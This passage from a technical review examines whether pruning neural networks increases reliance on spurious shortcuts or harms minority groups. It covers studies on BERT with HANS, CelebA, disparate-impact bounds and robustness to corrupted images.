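The relative bias is Δ for the pruned network divided by Δ for the dense one, so a value above 1 means that pruning widened the gap. On MultiNLI, Δ is (84.2 − 59.8) / 84.2 = 0.290 for the dense network and (84.0 − 54.7) / 84.0 = 0.349 at 40% sparsity, which gives a relative bias of 1.20. The table shows accuracy in percent, with relative bias averaged over the three tasks.

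| Sparsity | MultiNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric, version 1 | QQP | PAWS, Wikipedia | Average relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 58.9 | 90.9 | 48.9 | 1 |
| 20% | 84.4 | 55.5 | 86.5 | 57.0 | 90.7 | 47.2 | 1.088 |
| 40% | 84.0 | 54.7 | 86.4 | 57.2 | 90.5 | 46.6 | 1.101 |
| 60% | 83.4 | 52.8 | 86.3 | 56.9 | 90.2 | 45.9 | 1.132 |
| 70% | 81.8 | 52.2 | 85.9 | 56.6 | 89.5 | 45.4 | 1.127 |

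At 40% sparsity, ordinary accuracy had changed by less than half a point on every task, but HANS accuracy had fallen by 5.1 points. Most of that fall had already happened at 20% sparsity. Guessing gives 50% on HANS, so the dense network was only 9.8 points above chance. The pruned network was 4.7 points above chance at 40% sparsity and 2.2 points above at 70%.

The evidence from FEVER is weaker. At 70% sparsity, accuracy on the two symmetric sets was down by 2.3 and 1.2 points, but with 712 examples the standard error of a single accuracy figure is about 1.8 points. Relative bias is also a flawed measure. On MultiNLI, this ratio improved slightly between 60% and 70% sparsity, from 1.266 to 1.249, only because ordinary accuracy fell faster than HANS accuracy.

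Structured pruning had a similar effect. Du and colleagues removed 28 of BERT's 144 attention heads, the units that combine information from different words. In three networks pruned this way, MultiNLI accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the dense network's, but HANS accuracy fell to between 53.7% and 55.5%.

Du and colleagues also tested smaller networks with 66 million parameters. Two were trained by distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a larger one, and both had an average relative bias of 1.16. Two six-layer networks made without distillation had values of 1.16 and 1.13. Du and colleagues concluded that the compression process contributes to the bias, but the networks made without distillation had most of the same excess, so small size could account for much of it. Magnitude pruning to about the same number of parameters gave only 1.10.

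### Easy and hard examples

Du and colleagues attributed the loss of robustness to overfitting on easy examples. They used an existing split of MultiNLI, in which an example is easy if a classifier can label it from the second sentence alone. At 40% sparsity, the network correctly classified 91.0% of the easy examples and 74.9% of the hard ones, a gap of 16.1 points. At 85% sparsity, the gap was 22.7 points.

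This is consistent with greater reliance on shortcuts, but almost any damage to a network could have the same effect, because hard examples tend to be closer to the point where the prediction changes. Du and colleagues limited their main tests to 70% sparsity because training became unstable above it, and the larger figure comes from a network beyond that limit.

Their remedy uses pruning to find the easy examples. They prune BERT to five sparsities and record each training example's loss at each sparsity. Examples whose loss hardly varies count as easy. They rescale the variance of the losses to give each example a difficulty *d* between a minimum α and 1. They then raise each of the dense network's predicted probabilities to the power *d*, rescale the results to sum to 1, and train the pruned network partly on them.

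Suppose the dense network gives the three MultiNLI labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. For the hardest example, *d* is 1 and the probabilities stay the same. For the easiest, *d* is 0.5 (the α used for MultiNLI), and they become about 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16. The pruned network is therefore trained to be less confident on examples that a shortcut can solve.

At 40% sparsity, the remedy raised HANS accuracy from 54.7% to 58.6%, just below the dense network's 59.8%. Distillation without the adjustment reached 56.2%, so part of the gain came from copying the dense network. On FEVER, the remedy raised accuracy on the two symmetric sets to 61.9% and 66.4%. Both are higher than the dense network's, but the comparison favours the pruned network because only it had the new training target.

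### Later tests on language models

A year later, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022) tested BERT on the same three tasks in *A Win-win Deal* and got a different result. They found that BERT slightly outperformed the dense network on HANS and PAWS when pruned by ordinary magnitude pruning or with a mask trained on the ordinary loss. They suggested that pruning may have removed some parameters related to the shortcut.

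At 70 to 90% sparsity, some networks' PAWS scores rose sharply while their ordinary accuracy collapsed. These higher scores were misleading because the dataset's classes are unbalanced, so even random guessing can beat a biased network on PAWS. Liu and colleagues therefore counted a higher PAWS score as an improvement only if ordinary accuracy held up.

Training time may explain part of the disagreement. Du and colleagues trained every network for five passes and pruned during those passes. Liu and colleagues started from a fully fine-tuned BERT and trained the pruned networks for longer than the dense one, because good sparse networks took longer to find. On these tasks, accuracy on shortcut-breaking tests keeps rising after ordinary accuracy has levelled off, so longer training could make pruning appear to help. Longer training had this effect on ordinary accuracy in Jin and colleagues'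 experiments.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) shows how much a dense control with the same fine-tuning can matter. In a vision transformer, an image network built from attention heads, fine-tuning without pruning changed the accuracy of individual classes with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. When the network was also pruned to 70%, the standard deviation was 5.7 points. Much of this is noise, since each class had only 50 validation images, but without the dense control all of the change would have been attributed to pruning.

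Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, avoided the problem by freezing BERT's weights after fine-tuning. They trained only a mask over attention heads and feed-forward layers to match the dense network's predictions. They repeated this with 12 random seeds and tested the pruned networks on HANS pairs that share words but are not entailments. A network that relied entirely on word overlap would score 0% on these pairs.

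At 50% sparsity, all 12 subnetworks were within 3 points of the dense network on MultiNLI but varied widely on HANS. On one type of HANS pair (for example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" followed by "The actor ran"), accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. Some subnetworks did well on one type and badly on another. At 70% sparsity, almost all of them had close to zero accuracy on nearly every type, though their accuracy on MultiNLI was still about 75%. No subnetwork sparser than 30% did as well as the dense network on HANS.

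An analysis by Bhaskar and colleagues suggests why pruning had this effect. Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, and four of them mainly linked words that occurred in both sentences. These nine were already in subnetworks taken from early in fine-tuning, before BERT did well on HANS. BERT later improved by adding heads that used the output of these nine. Pruning kept the nine, which account for most of the ordinary accuracy, and removed some of the heads added later. Removing the nine instead doesn't help, because the later heads depend on them. When the researchers removed them from the full network, HANS accuracy dropped sharply.

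Liu and colleagues also froze the weights while training masks, but they found a small improvement on HANS. They trained masks over 84 million individual weights using the correct labels, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues masked only whole heads and layers and trained the masks to copy the dense network. Bhaskar and colleagues chose larger units partly because a mask with millions of entries can change a network's behaviour considerably. Training such a mask on labels is partly a new round of learning, which could explain the improvement.

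The effect also depends on the dataset. *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* (Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto, 2024) compared 18 compression settings for BERT, some of which removed 20 to 80% of the attention heads. Worst-group accuracy generally fell on MultiNLI and on a set of US Supreme Court opinions. It rose for most compressed models on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the shortcut is any mention of a group such as Muslims or women. Removing individual weights gave similar trends. The researchers suspected that the uncompressed BERT overfits CivilComments, so a smaller network generalises better. They did not measure flip rates.

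### Why robust networks can be easier to prune

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that networks trained with large learning rates relied less on shortcuts and were also easier to prune. Their experiments suggest that large learning rates produce both effects, rather than that pruning and robustness help each other.

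They defined prunability using accuracy on an unbiased test set. If *f* is the network and *f*^(κ) is the same network with a fraction κ of its parameters removed in whole neurons or filters, then

prunability at κ = accuracy of *f*^(κ) / accuracy of *f*.

A network whose accuracy falls from 90% to 45% after losing half its parameters has a prunability of 0.5 at that level. The reported scores combine these ratios across nine levels, from 10% to 90% of parameters removed, and a score of 1 would mean no loss of accuracy on average.

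The datasets ranged from artificial patterns to CelebA and Waterbirds. In Colored MNIST the shortcut is the digit's colour, and in Double MNIST it is a brighter second digit beside the one to be classified. MNIST-CIFAR pairs a photograph of an object with a handwritten digit, which is the shortcut. The shortcut and label disagreed in 2.5% of the training images in Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, and usually in 10% of those in MNIST-CIFAR. Most networks trained at a constant learning rate until they classified every training image correctly.

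The table gives the lowest and highest values across the learning rates, which come from the paper's supplement. Accuracy is measured on an unbiased test set, except for CelebA, where the table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy | Prunability |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, ResNet-18 | 68.3% to 91.5% | 0.25 to 0.77 |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet-50 | 55.7% to 86.4% | 0.28 to 0.49 |
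| Double MNIST, ResNet-50 | 42.0% to 95.7% | 0.23 to 0.50 |
| Double MNIST, fully connected | 69.3% to 72.5% | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR, ResNet-18 | 26.2% to 47.5% | 0.31 to 0.74 |
| CelebA, Swin Transformer | 40.9% to 48.2% | 0.34 to 0.61 |

Both quantities generally rose with the learning rate, until it became so large that training broke down. The effect on accuracy was large for the ResNets and small for the fully connected network.

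Barsbey and colleagues attributed the gain in robustness to how the loss treats confident mistakes. Early in training, while the network mostly follows the shortcut, it gets bias-conflicting examples wrong. A large learning rate makes the weights grow quickly, and the output scores grow with them, so the network becomes more confident in every prediction, including the wrong ones.

Suppose the shortcut's class scores 2 points higher than the other class on every image. The cross-entropy loss is then ln(1 + e⁻²) = 0.13 on an aligned image and ln(1 + e²) = 2.13 on a conflicting one. If 2.5% of the images are conflicting, they produce 30% of the total loss. If all scores triple, the losses become 0.0025 and 6.00, and the same images produce 98% of the total. Training then concentrates on the conflicting images, much as if someone had upweighted them. In the experiments, networks in which conflicting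 images reached a larger share of the loss during training also ended with higher unbiased accuracy.

This process happens before pruning. Researchers have separate explanations for why large learning rates make networks compressible, so the learning rate is a common cause of compressibility and lower reliance on the shortcut. Across many trained networks, the easily pruned ones might well rely less on the shortcut, even if pruning never reduced any network's reliance.

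A network can also have one of these properties without the other. On Double MNIST, the fully connected network lost almost no accuracy when pruned but never exceeded 72.5% accuracy, while the ResNet-50 reached 95.7% with a prunability that never exceeded 0.50. Another training method, which seeks solutions whose loss changes little when the weights change, raised the prunability of a ResNet-18 on MNIST-CIFAR as high as 0.77, but the network's accuracy never exceeded 34.1%, well below the 47.5% achieved with a large learning rate.

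The learning rate could also confound experiments on pruning. If large updates also reduce reliance in a network that has already learned the shortcut, learning-rate rewinding could make a pruned network more robust than fine-tuning does, even if deleting weights contributed nothing. Barsbey and colleagues did not test this. In one experiment on ordinary photographs, nearly all the benefit of a high learning rate came within the first 1,000 updates, so the effect may be much weaker in a trained network.

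### Random masks during training

Le and colleagues motivated PruSC, their method for extracting a subnetwork that ignores the shortcut, with a small demonstration in favour of pruning. They used the two-moons dataset, two crescent-shaped groups of points on a plane. The horizontal coordinate almost separates the groups, so it acts as the shortcut, but following the shape of the crescents also requires the vertical coordinate.

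An ordinary network with five layers of 500 units separated the groups with a nearly straight vertical line, so it depended almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. Le and colleagues then trained the same architecture with random masks that removed half the weights in each layer, and removed the same fraction at random for testing. The boundary became curved, which meant the masked network used the vertical coordinate more. They took this as a sign that reducing a network's capacity can reduce its reliance on an easy feature.

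The random masks may matter more than the reduced capacity. Each unit in the first layer has one weight per coordinate, so with half of these weights masked, about a quarter of the units receive only the vertical coordinate. This hides the easy cue from part of the network during training. Reduced capacity is an unlikely explanation because the masked network still has about 500,000 of the full network's roughly one million weights, and it only has to separate two crescents.

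Pruning after training differs from masked training, where the remaining weights adjust to the absence of the masked ones, whether the mask changes at each step or stays fixed. In an ordinary trained network, the weights have adjusted to all the others being present, and learning the shortcut has already held back learning of the core feature. Removing half the weights at random afterwards does not undo that. De Moura Matos and colleagues' random pruning on BiasedMNIST is closer to pruning after training, and accuracy on the unbiased test set fell quickly.

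## When does pruning make errors on minority groups worse?

Studies of pruning often report error rates for separate groups without measuring reliance on a shortcut. In one such study, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18 networks to detect blond hair in CelebA images. The dense and pruned networks both trained for 10,000 steps, with gradual magnitude pruning applied during training. At 95% sparsity, overall accuracy fell only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the false positive rate (the share of people without blond hair whom the network labels blond) rose by 49.54% for men and by 6.32% for everyone else. The paper concludes that compression amplifies existing bias.

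### The CelebA errors in absolute terms

The two relative increases start from very different error rates. For dark-haired men, the rate rose by 49.54%, from 0.93% to 1.39%, which is 0.46 percentage points. For other dark-haired people, mostly women, it rose from 4.12% to 4.39%, or 0.27 points.

The table adds the errors on people with blond hair. The error rates come from the paper's appendix, and the shares of test images and of added errors are calculated from those rates.

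| Group | Share of test images | Error, dense | Error, 95% sparsity | Change in points | Share of added errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired men | 38% | 0.93% | 1.39% | +0.46 | 13% |
| Dark-haired women | 49% | 4.12% | 4.39% | +0.27 | 10% |
| Blond women | 12% | 19.09% | 26.78% | +7.69 | 73% |
| Blond men | 1% | 62.65% | 67.92% | +5.27 | 4% |

Blond women account for nearly three quarters of the added errors. In relative terms, total error rose 24.5% for men and 24.7% for women. Accuracy on blond men, the worst-performing group, fell from 37% to 32%.

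The pruned networks do not seem to rely more on gender. The gender shortcut is to label women blond and men not blond, so a network that relied on it more would label more women and fewer men blond, regardless of hair color. But the pruned networks labelled more dark-haired men blond and missed more blond women. Among blond people, the dense networks labelled women blond 43.6 percentage points more often than men, and pruning narrowed that gap to 41.1 points. Among dark-haired people, the gap narrowed from 3.2 to 3.0 points.

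Hooker and colleagues linked the rise in men's false positives to the rarity of blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training set, compared with 14% for blond women. But false positives occur among men who are not blond, a large group for whom the shortcut gives the right answer. Nearly all of the rise came from older men, whose false positive rate went from 1.12% to 2.25%, while the rate for young men went from 0.81% to 0.86%. Older men are more likely to have grey hair, which a pruned network might mistake for blond, though nobody checked this.

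### Images on which dense and pruned networks disagree

Measuring error rates by group requires group labels. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to find the images affected by pruning without them. The study trained 30 dense networks and 30 networks at each sparsity, and for each image took the class that most networks in a set chose. An image is a pruning-identified exemplar if the dense set and the pruned set chose different classes. The method ignores the true label, so an exemplar can be an image whose classification pruning corrected.

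The 2020 paper also gives a graded measure of how much pruning changes the networks' votes on an image. For each class, it takes the absolute difference between the number of dense and pruned networks that vote for it, then sums these differences to get a distance. Suppose 20 of 30 dense networks and 8 of 30 pruned ones label a face blond. The distance is |20 − 8| + |10 − 22| = 24, and the majority has changed, so the face is an exemplar. If the blond votes fall from 29 to 17, the distance is also 24, but the majority stays the same, so the face is not an exemplar. The graded measure ranks both faces equally high for human inspection.

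At 90% sparsity, 10.27% of ImageNet test images were exemplars. Dense networks classified only 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all test images. In a human study, 85 participants judged the label wrong or impossible to determine for 20% of the exemplars and 9% of other images. They found several objects in 59% of the exemplars and 40% of other images. Telling apart similar classes, such as rock crab and fiddler crab, was necessary for 44% of the exemplars and 9% of other images.

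Many exemplars are therefore images with no clear right answer, on which a small disturbance can change the majority prediction. Results in the 2019 paper support this. Storing the weights in 16-bit precision left accuracy almost unchanged, at 76.65%, but produced 2,019 exemplars, more than the 1,819 produced by pruning 30% of the weights. Comparing two separate sets of 30 dense networks would show how many exemplars arise without compression.

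The CelebA figures are harder to use. At 90% sparsity, the 2019 paper counts 16.17% of the test images as exemplars and gives an accuracy of about 50% on them. Errors on those images alone would then make up about 8% of the test set, but the total error was below 6%, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

Hooker and colleagues also found that attributes rare in the CelebA training set were over-represented among the exemplars. They had already suggested in their 2019 paper that dense networks use most of their capacity on rare examples, and that pruning removes this capacity. Bias-conflicting images are also likely to be exemplars, because their conflicting cues may place them near the network's decision boundary. Ambiguous or mislabelled images can lie near the boundary too, so the fact that an image is an exemplar doesn't show that the network relies on a shortcut.

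### Why some groups lose more than others

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derived a bound on how much pruning can harm a group. Let θ be the trained weights, θ̄ the same weights with the pruned ones set to zero, and *J*ₐ the average loss on group *a*. The damage to the group is

*R*(*a*) = *J*ₐ(θ̄) − *J*ₐ(θ).

Pruning moves the weights by a distance ‖θ̄ − θ‖. Expanding the group's loss around θ to second order gives

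*R*(*a*) ≤ ‖*g*ₐ‖ · ‖θ̄ − θ‖ + ½ λₐ · ‖θ̄ − θ‖² + terms of order ‖θ̄ − θ‖³.

Here *g*ₐ is the gradient, or slope, of the group's loss at the trained weights. The curvature term λₐ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and measures how sharply the slope can change. The distance is the same for every group, so differences in the bound come from slope and curvature.

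Suppose, as an invented example, that the distance is 0.5 and the last terms are negligible. The loss of a group with slope 0.1 and curvature 1 can rise by at most 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.175. For a group with slope 0.8 and curvature 4, the limit is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, about five times as much.

Small groups tend to have steeper slopes because training minimises the average loss over all examples. At the minimum, the groups' gradients, weighted by group size, cancel out. With two groups of sizes *n*ₐ and *n*_b this means

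*n*ₐ*g*ₐ + *n*_b*g*_b = 0, and so ‖*g*_b‖ / ‖*g*ₐ‖ = *n*ₐ / *n*_b.

Waterbirds has 4,555 bias-aligned training images and 240 bias-conflicting ones, so the slope for the conflicting group would be 19 times as steep as the slope for the aligned group. This ratio matters less for a network that fits every training image, because both slopes are close to zero.

Curvature depends partly on how unsure the network is. For a two-class network that gives one class a probability *f*, one part of the bound on λₐ grows with the prediction error. The other is proportional to *f*(1 − *f*), which is 0.25 when *f* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *f* is 0.99. Pruning can therefore hurt a group more when its examples lie near the decision boundary.

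The result is an upper limit, so a group with a higher limit is not necessarily harmed more by pruning. The expansion is most accurate for small changes to the weights, and it leaves out retraining, which could help some groups recover more than others. The result also applies to any group with a steep or sharply curved loss, whether the cause is a shortcut, blurred images or too few examples.

Tran and colleagues tested the account by training a ResNet-18 to predict ethnicity on UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. As they pruned more weights, accuracy held steady or rose for the largest group (42% of the images) and dropped sharply for the smallest (7%). The slopes and curvatures differed between the groups in the predicted direction. In this and most of their other experiments, the groups were the classes themselves and there was no spurious feature,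 so the results show only that pruning lowers accuracy on rare or difficult classes.

In one experiment, the groups did differ from the classes: Tran and colleagues used a small network to predict ethnicity and compared its accuracy across age groups. With ordinary pruning, the accuracy gap between the best and worst age groups fell from 17.9 points at 30% sparsity to 13.4 points at 90%.

One remedy is to retrain the network to minimise the overall loss while keeping every group's loss equal to it. In practice, training adds a penalty for each group whose loss deviates and adjusts the penalties as it goes. Equalising the slopes and curvatures of the groups' losses directly would follow the theory more closely, but took more than ten times as long. Applying the remedy to the pruned network often worked better than applying it only to the dense one, especially at high sparsity. In the age experiment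 at 90% sparsity, the remedy reduced the gap from 13.4 to 5 points, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%.

The remedy needs group labels during training, and its effect on a shortcut would depend on the choice of groups. A network could equalise the losses of two groups, waterbirds and landbirds, and still classify by background. The penalty would discourage the shortcut if the groups were all four combinations of bird and background, much as upweighting the minority groups does.

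### Accurate networks at very high sparsity

Removing 90% of a network's weights does not have to harm some groups more than others. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh, 2023) trained ResNet-18 networks on CelebA at sparsities from 80% to 99.5%. The networks were trained for longer than those of Hooker and colleagues, and weights were ranked across the whole network, so some layers could lose a larger share than others. Most of the networks predicted all 40 CelebA attributes at once.

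They separated two kinds of bias. Systematic bias means consistent errors in the outputs, such as not predicting the rarer value of an attribute often enough. Category bias means unequal treatment of groups such as men and women, which they measured by bias amplification. For an attribute more common among women, bias amplification is the share of women among the people the network labels with the attribute, minus the share of women among those who actually have it.

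The error rates from the 2020 blond-hair experiment illustrate this measure. Women were 93.2% of the blond people in the test set and 94.6% of those the dense networks labelled blond, so bias amplification was 1.4 points. At 95% sparsity, women were 93.2% of those labelled blond, so bias amplification was about zero. By this measure, pruning removed the bias, even though the false positive rates seemed to show that pruning amplified it.

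The next table gives averages from Iofinova and colleagues over the attributes. "Uncertain" predictions have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

| Sparsity | Accuracy | Uncertain predictions | Rarer value, predicted ÷ actual | Gender bias amplification, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.4% | 13.9% | 0.90 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 91.0% | 18.6% | 0.89 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 91.3% | 20.7% | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| 98% | 91.5% | 23.7% | 0.85 | 2.9 |
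| 99.5% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 0.81 | 4.0 |

Accuracy never fell below the dense network's. Gender bias changed little up to 90% sparsity, then nearly doubled by 99.5%. Bias rose less for age and hardly at all for pale skin. The rise was small for blond hair, from 2.4 points in the dense network to 2.8 at 95% sparsity and 3.6 at 99.5%, but large for "oval face", from 4.2 to 17.0 points. An average can also hide shifts in opposite directions, as *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) reports for language models.

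The oval-face result suggests how uncertainty can lead to differences between groups. At 99.5% sparsity, the network was uncertain about 85% of the faces and labelled only about half as many oval as it should have. When few faces score above the 0.5 cutoff, a modest effect of gender on the score can determine which ones do.

Iofinova and colleagues therefore tried moving the cutoffs. They chose each attribute's cutoff without using gender, so that the network assigned the attribute to the right proportion of people in a validation set. This almost eliminated bias amplification up to 90% sparsity and reduced it above that. Moving a cutoff doesn't change the network's weights or scores, so bias amplification can change substantially while the network computes exactly the same features.

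Their other countermeasure was to replace the pruned network's answers with correct labels on the images where the dense network's predictions were most uncertain. Replacing the answers on 5% of the images reduced average bias amplification at 99.5% sparsity by 23%, and replacing 10% reduced it by 35%. Using the dense network's answers instead of correct labels also helped at the highest sparsities. A company would have to store the corrected answers alongside the model, so this works only for inputs known in advance.

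Dense networks trained on one attribute at a time had much higher gender bias than jointly trained ones (about 15 points compared with 4 for "oval face"), but pruning them had little further effect. Iofinova and colleagues suggested that learning 40 attributes together gives a network more varied features, which protect it from bias until extreme sparsity compresses them.

They also tested reliance on a shortcut almost directly. They marked photographs by turning them grey or adding a small yellow square. In the training set, they marked 95% of the images with blond hair and 5% of those without. They used the same split for smiling and a 65-to-35 split for two harder attributes. In the test set, the mark appeared equally often with both labels. All the networks, including the dense ones, became heavily biased towards the mark, and pruning increased this bias only slightly, for example for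 "smiling" and "big nose". If the marked test images were otherwise like the rest, the bias must come from the mark, so this is fairly good evidence that magnitude pruning mostly left reliance on it unchanged.

Networks also rely on other cues when the core feature is missing from the input. The standard CelebA crop often cuts off the neck, so a network has to predict "wearing a necktie" from the face. With uncropped photographs, bias amplification for neckties fell from 4.6 to 0.9 points in the dense network and from 8.7 to 3.1 points at 99.5% sparsity. Pruning could similarly increase reliance on other cues if it destroys information about the core feature inside the network.

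### Unequal damage in balanced data

A class can suffer from pruning even if it is as common as the others. Good, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, used datasets with equal numbers of images in every class. A class's recall is the share of its images that the network classifies correctly. They compared each class's recall *R* with overall accuracy *A* by computing

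*B* = (*R* − *A*) / *A*

before and after pruning. They then fitted a line through the origin to the two sets of values. A slope above 1 means that the existing differences between classes have widened relative to accuracy.

In the paper's example, accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, while recall falls from 90% to 70% for one class and from 70% to 50% for another. Both classes lose 20 points, but *B* goes from ±1/8 to ±1/6, so the slope is 4/3.

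They trained 30 networks for each setting and fine-tuned them after pruning. With magnitude pruning, slopes were generally below 1 at low sparsity and above 1 at high sparsity. For a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the typical spread in recall (the square root of the average variance) was 6.2 points before pruning, 5.8 at 50% sparsity, 6.7 at 90% and 11.9 at 98%. For the smaller ResNet-20, the spread was 17.8 points at 98% sparsity.

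Accuracy rose at the low sparsities where the differences narrowed. Good and colleagues saw this as a corrective effect of moderate pruning. But they compared networks that had been pruned and then fine-tuned with the originals, so the extra training could also explain the improvement. Comparing the pruned networks with a dense network given the same fine-tuning would show whether pruning contributed.

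A slope below 1 doesn't always mean classes have become more equal. Random pruning gave negative slopes at every sparsity because it changed which classes did well, but the spread in recall rose to about 39 points at 50% sparsity.

Their new pruning rule discounts the effect of weight decay (the penalty on large weights) when it scores each weight. At 98% sparsity, this reduced the spread from 11.9 to 10.2 points, so which weights are removed matters somewhat, even at the same final size.

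Temporary pruning might help rare features. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (2026) considers a method that hides some neurons while the network computes its output but continues to update them. Hiding neurons that hold a rare feature increases the error signal for that feature, and the updates then strengthen those neurons. This argument depends on restoring the hidden neurons, so it does not apply to permanent pruning.

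### Greater reliance or lost capacity?

If pruning increases errors on a minority group, the network may be relying more on the shortcut, or it may have lost information about rare examples. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of speech systems, describes how compression could suppress spurious cues or make a model lose information about underrepresented groups.

Recent work on medical images favours lost capacity as the explanation. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) pruned networks for chest X-rays and skin lesions by four methods, at sparsities up to 95%. With every method, accuracy generally fell earlier and further on rare diseases than on common ones. They suggested that a network has fewer redundant pathways for rare diseases, which fits the finding in *FairDropout*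 that predictions on minority examples depend on fewer neurons.

Khalid and colleagues also compared heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. How much the heatmaps changed depended mainly on the pruning method, with no consistent difference between rare and common diseases. For the two methods that selected weights using gradients and then trained the sparse network, covering the highlighted regions still reduced confidence substantially at high sparsity, even as accuracy fell. This suggests that the networks could lose accuracy on rare diseases without a matching change in which regions influenced their predictions. However, a heatmap cannot separate two features in the same region, and the researchers did not add or remove any known shortcut.

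Poor pruning technique can produce the same symptom. *Input-Layer Starvation* (Biswas, 2026) reports an experiment on a small network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types. Removing 80% of the weights in every layer halved the network's average score across classes (macro-F1), from 0.542 to 0.271, and seriously harmed 17 classes. The first layer had only 192 weights, and pruning left 38. Leaving that layer unpruned cut the loss in score to 0.013, although the network was almost as sparse. Recomputing the stored averages used for normalisation, without changing any weights, cut the loss to 0.039. Most of the damage therefore came from a bottleneck in the first layer that a different procedure avoids. Large image networks have far more weights in their first layer, so this fault is less likely to explain the results on CelebA.

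Group error rates are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Suppose someone could edit photographs of blond men to change only the gender cues, leaving the hair as it is. In the invented example below, the edit never turns a correct answer into a wrong one, so the flip rate is the difference between the first two columns.

| Network | Correct on blond men | Correct on the edited photographs | Flip rate |
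|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Pruned network A | 30% | 85% | 55% |
| Pruned network B | 30% | 70% | 40% |

Both pruned networks lose 10 points of accuracy on blond men. Network A relies more on gender than it did before pruning, while network B relies on gender as much as before but has become worse at recognising blond hair. Photographs of real blond women cannot replace the edited photographs, because women in the dataset also differ from men in hairstyle, make-up and lighting. The CelebA gaps computed from real men and women are therefore only suggestive evidence of how much a network relies on gender.

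Each study lacks a different measurement:

| Study | Measurement that would help decide |
|---|---|
| Hooker and colleagues, 2020 | Predictions on the same faces with different gender cues and unchanged hair |
| Hooker and colleagues, 2019 | Disagreement between two sets of dense networks, and the effect of swapping a known cue in the exemplars |
| Tran and colleagues | Losses for groups that combine the label with a spurious feature, and flip rates before and after pruning |
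| Iofinova and colleagues | Predictions on each photograph with and without the yellow square |
| Good and colleagues | Results for equally fine-tuned dense networks, and flip rates on data with a known shortcut |
| Khalid and colleagues | Changes in prediction after adding or removing a known artifact |

Iofinova and colleagues could have made the missing measurement most easily, because they had already written the code to add the square. They could have run each test photograph through the dense and pruned networks with and without the square, and measured how often adding it flipped the prediction at each sparsity. Accuracy on the unmarked photographs would then have shown how well the networks could still recognize hair or smiles.

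## Do lottery tickets hold up better under distribution shift?

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is later given. One kind breaks a shortcut, as in the Waterbirds test set, where the background no longer predicts the bird. Research on lottery tickets has mostly used another kind, in which the images become blurred, noisy or foggy but show the same scenes. Two 2021 studies of this second kind reached opposite conclusions about pruning.

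### Pruning limits on corrupted images

Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, asked whether a pruned network that matches the dense one on ordinary test images also matches it on harder ones. They defined a network's prune potential on test data *D* as the highest sparsity at which

error of the pruned network on *D* − error of the dense network on *D* ≤ 0.5 percentage points.

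Suppose a dense network misclassifies 8% of clean images and 30% of noisy ones. Pruning raises these errors to 8.1% and 30.4% at 50% sparsity, and to 8.4% and 31.2% at 85%. If these are the only sparsities tested, the prune potential is 85% on clean images and 50% on noisy ones. A small loss of accuracy can therefore cause a large drop in prune potential.

The harder images came mainly from CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which are copies of standard test sets with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. Each corruption comes in five levels of severity, and Liebenwein and colleagues used the middle one. The table shows prune potential on clean images and its average over the corruptions.

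| Network and data | Parts removed | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Filters | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Filters | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Filters | 86.2% | 75.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Weights | 85.8% | 63.6% |
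| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Filters | 13.7% | 13.5% |

For some kinds of noise, the ResNet-20's prune potential fell almost to zero, so any pruning could lower accuracy by more than half a point. When the images were corrupted, the pruned ResNet-20s lost more accuracy than the dense one, but the extra loss reached only about 2 points for weight pruning and 3 points for filter pruning.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to shortcuts. In 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, they masked the pixels that mattered least to one network's confidence, one by one, until 10% remained. Networks pruned from a dense ResNet-20 could make confident predictions from the pixels chosen for it, but a separately trained dense network could not. Pixels chosen for the pruned networks also worked for their dense parent. The similarity disappeared only at 98% sparsity, where ordinary accuracy had also fallen. Pruning and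 retraining had therefore preserved most of how the parent classified images. A network pruned from a parent that relies on backgrounds would probably rely on them too, although this experiment involved no known shortcut.

Adding corruptions to the training images recovered much of the lost prune potential. The potential was still sometimes much lower on corruptions left out of training, even though these came from the same four families as the training corruptions (noise, blur, weather and digital). Liebenwein and colleagues concluded that pruned networks have enough capacity for corrupted images but need to be trained on them. They advised against pruning at all where unexpected shifts may occur.

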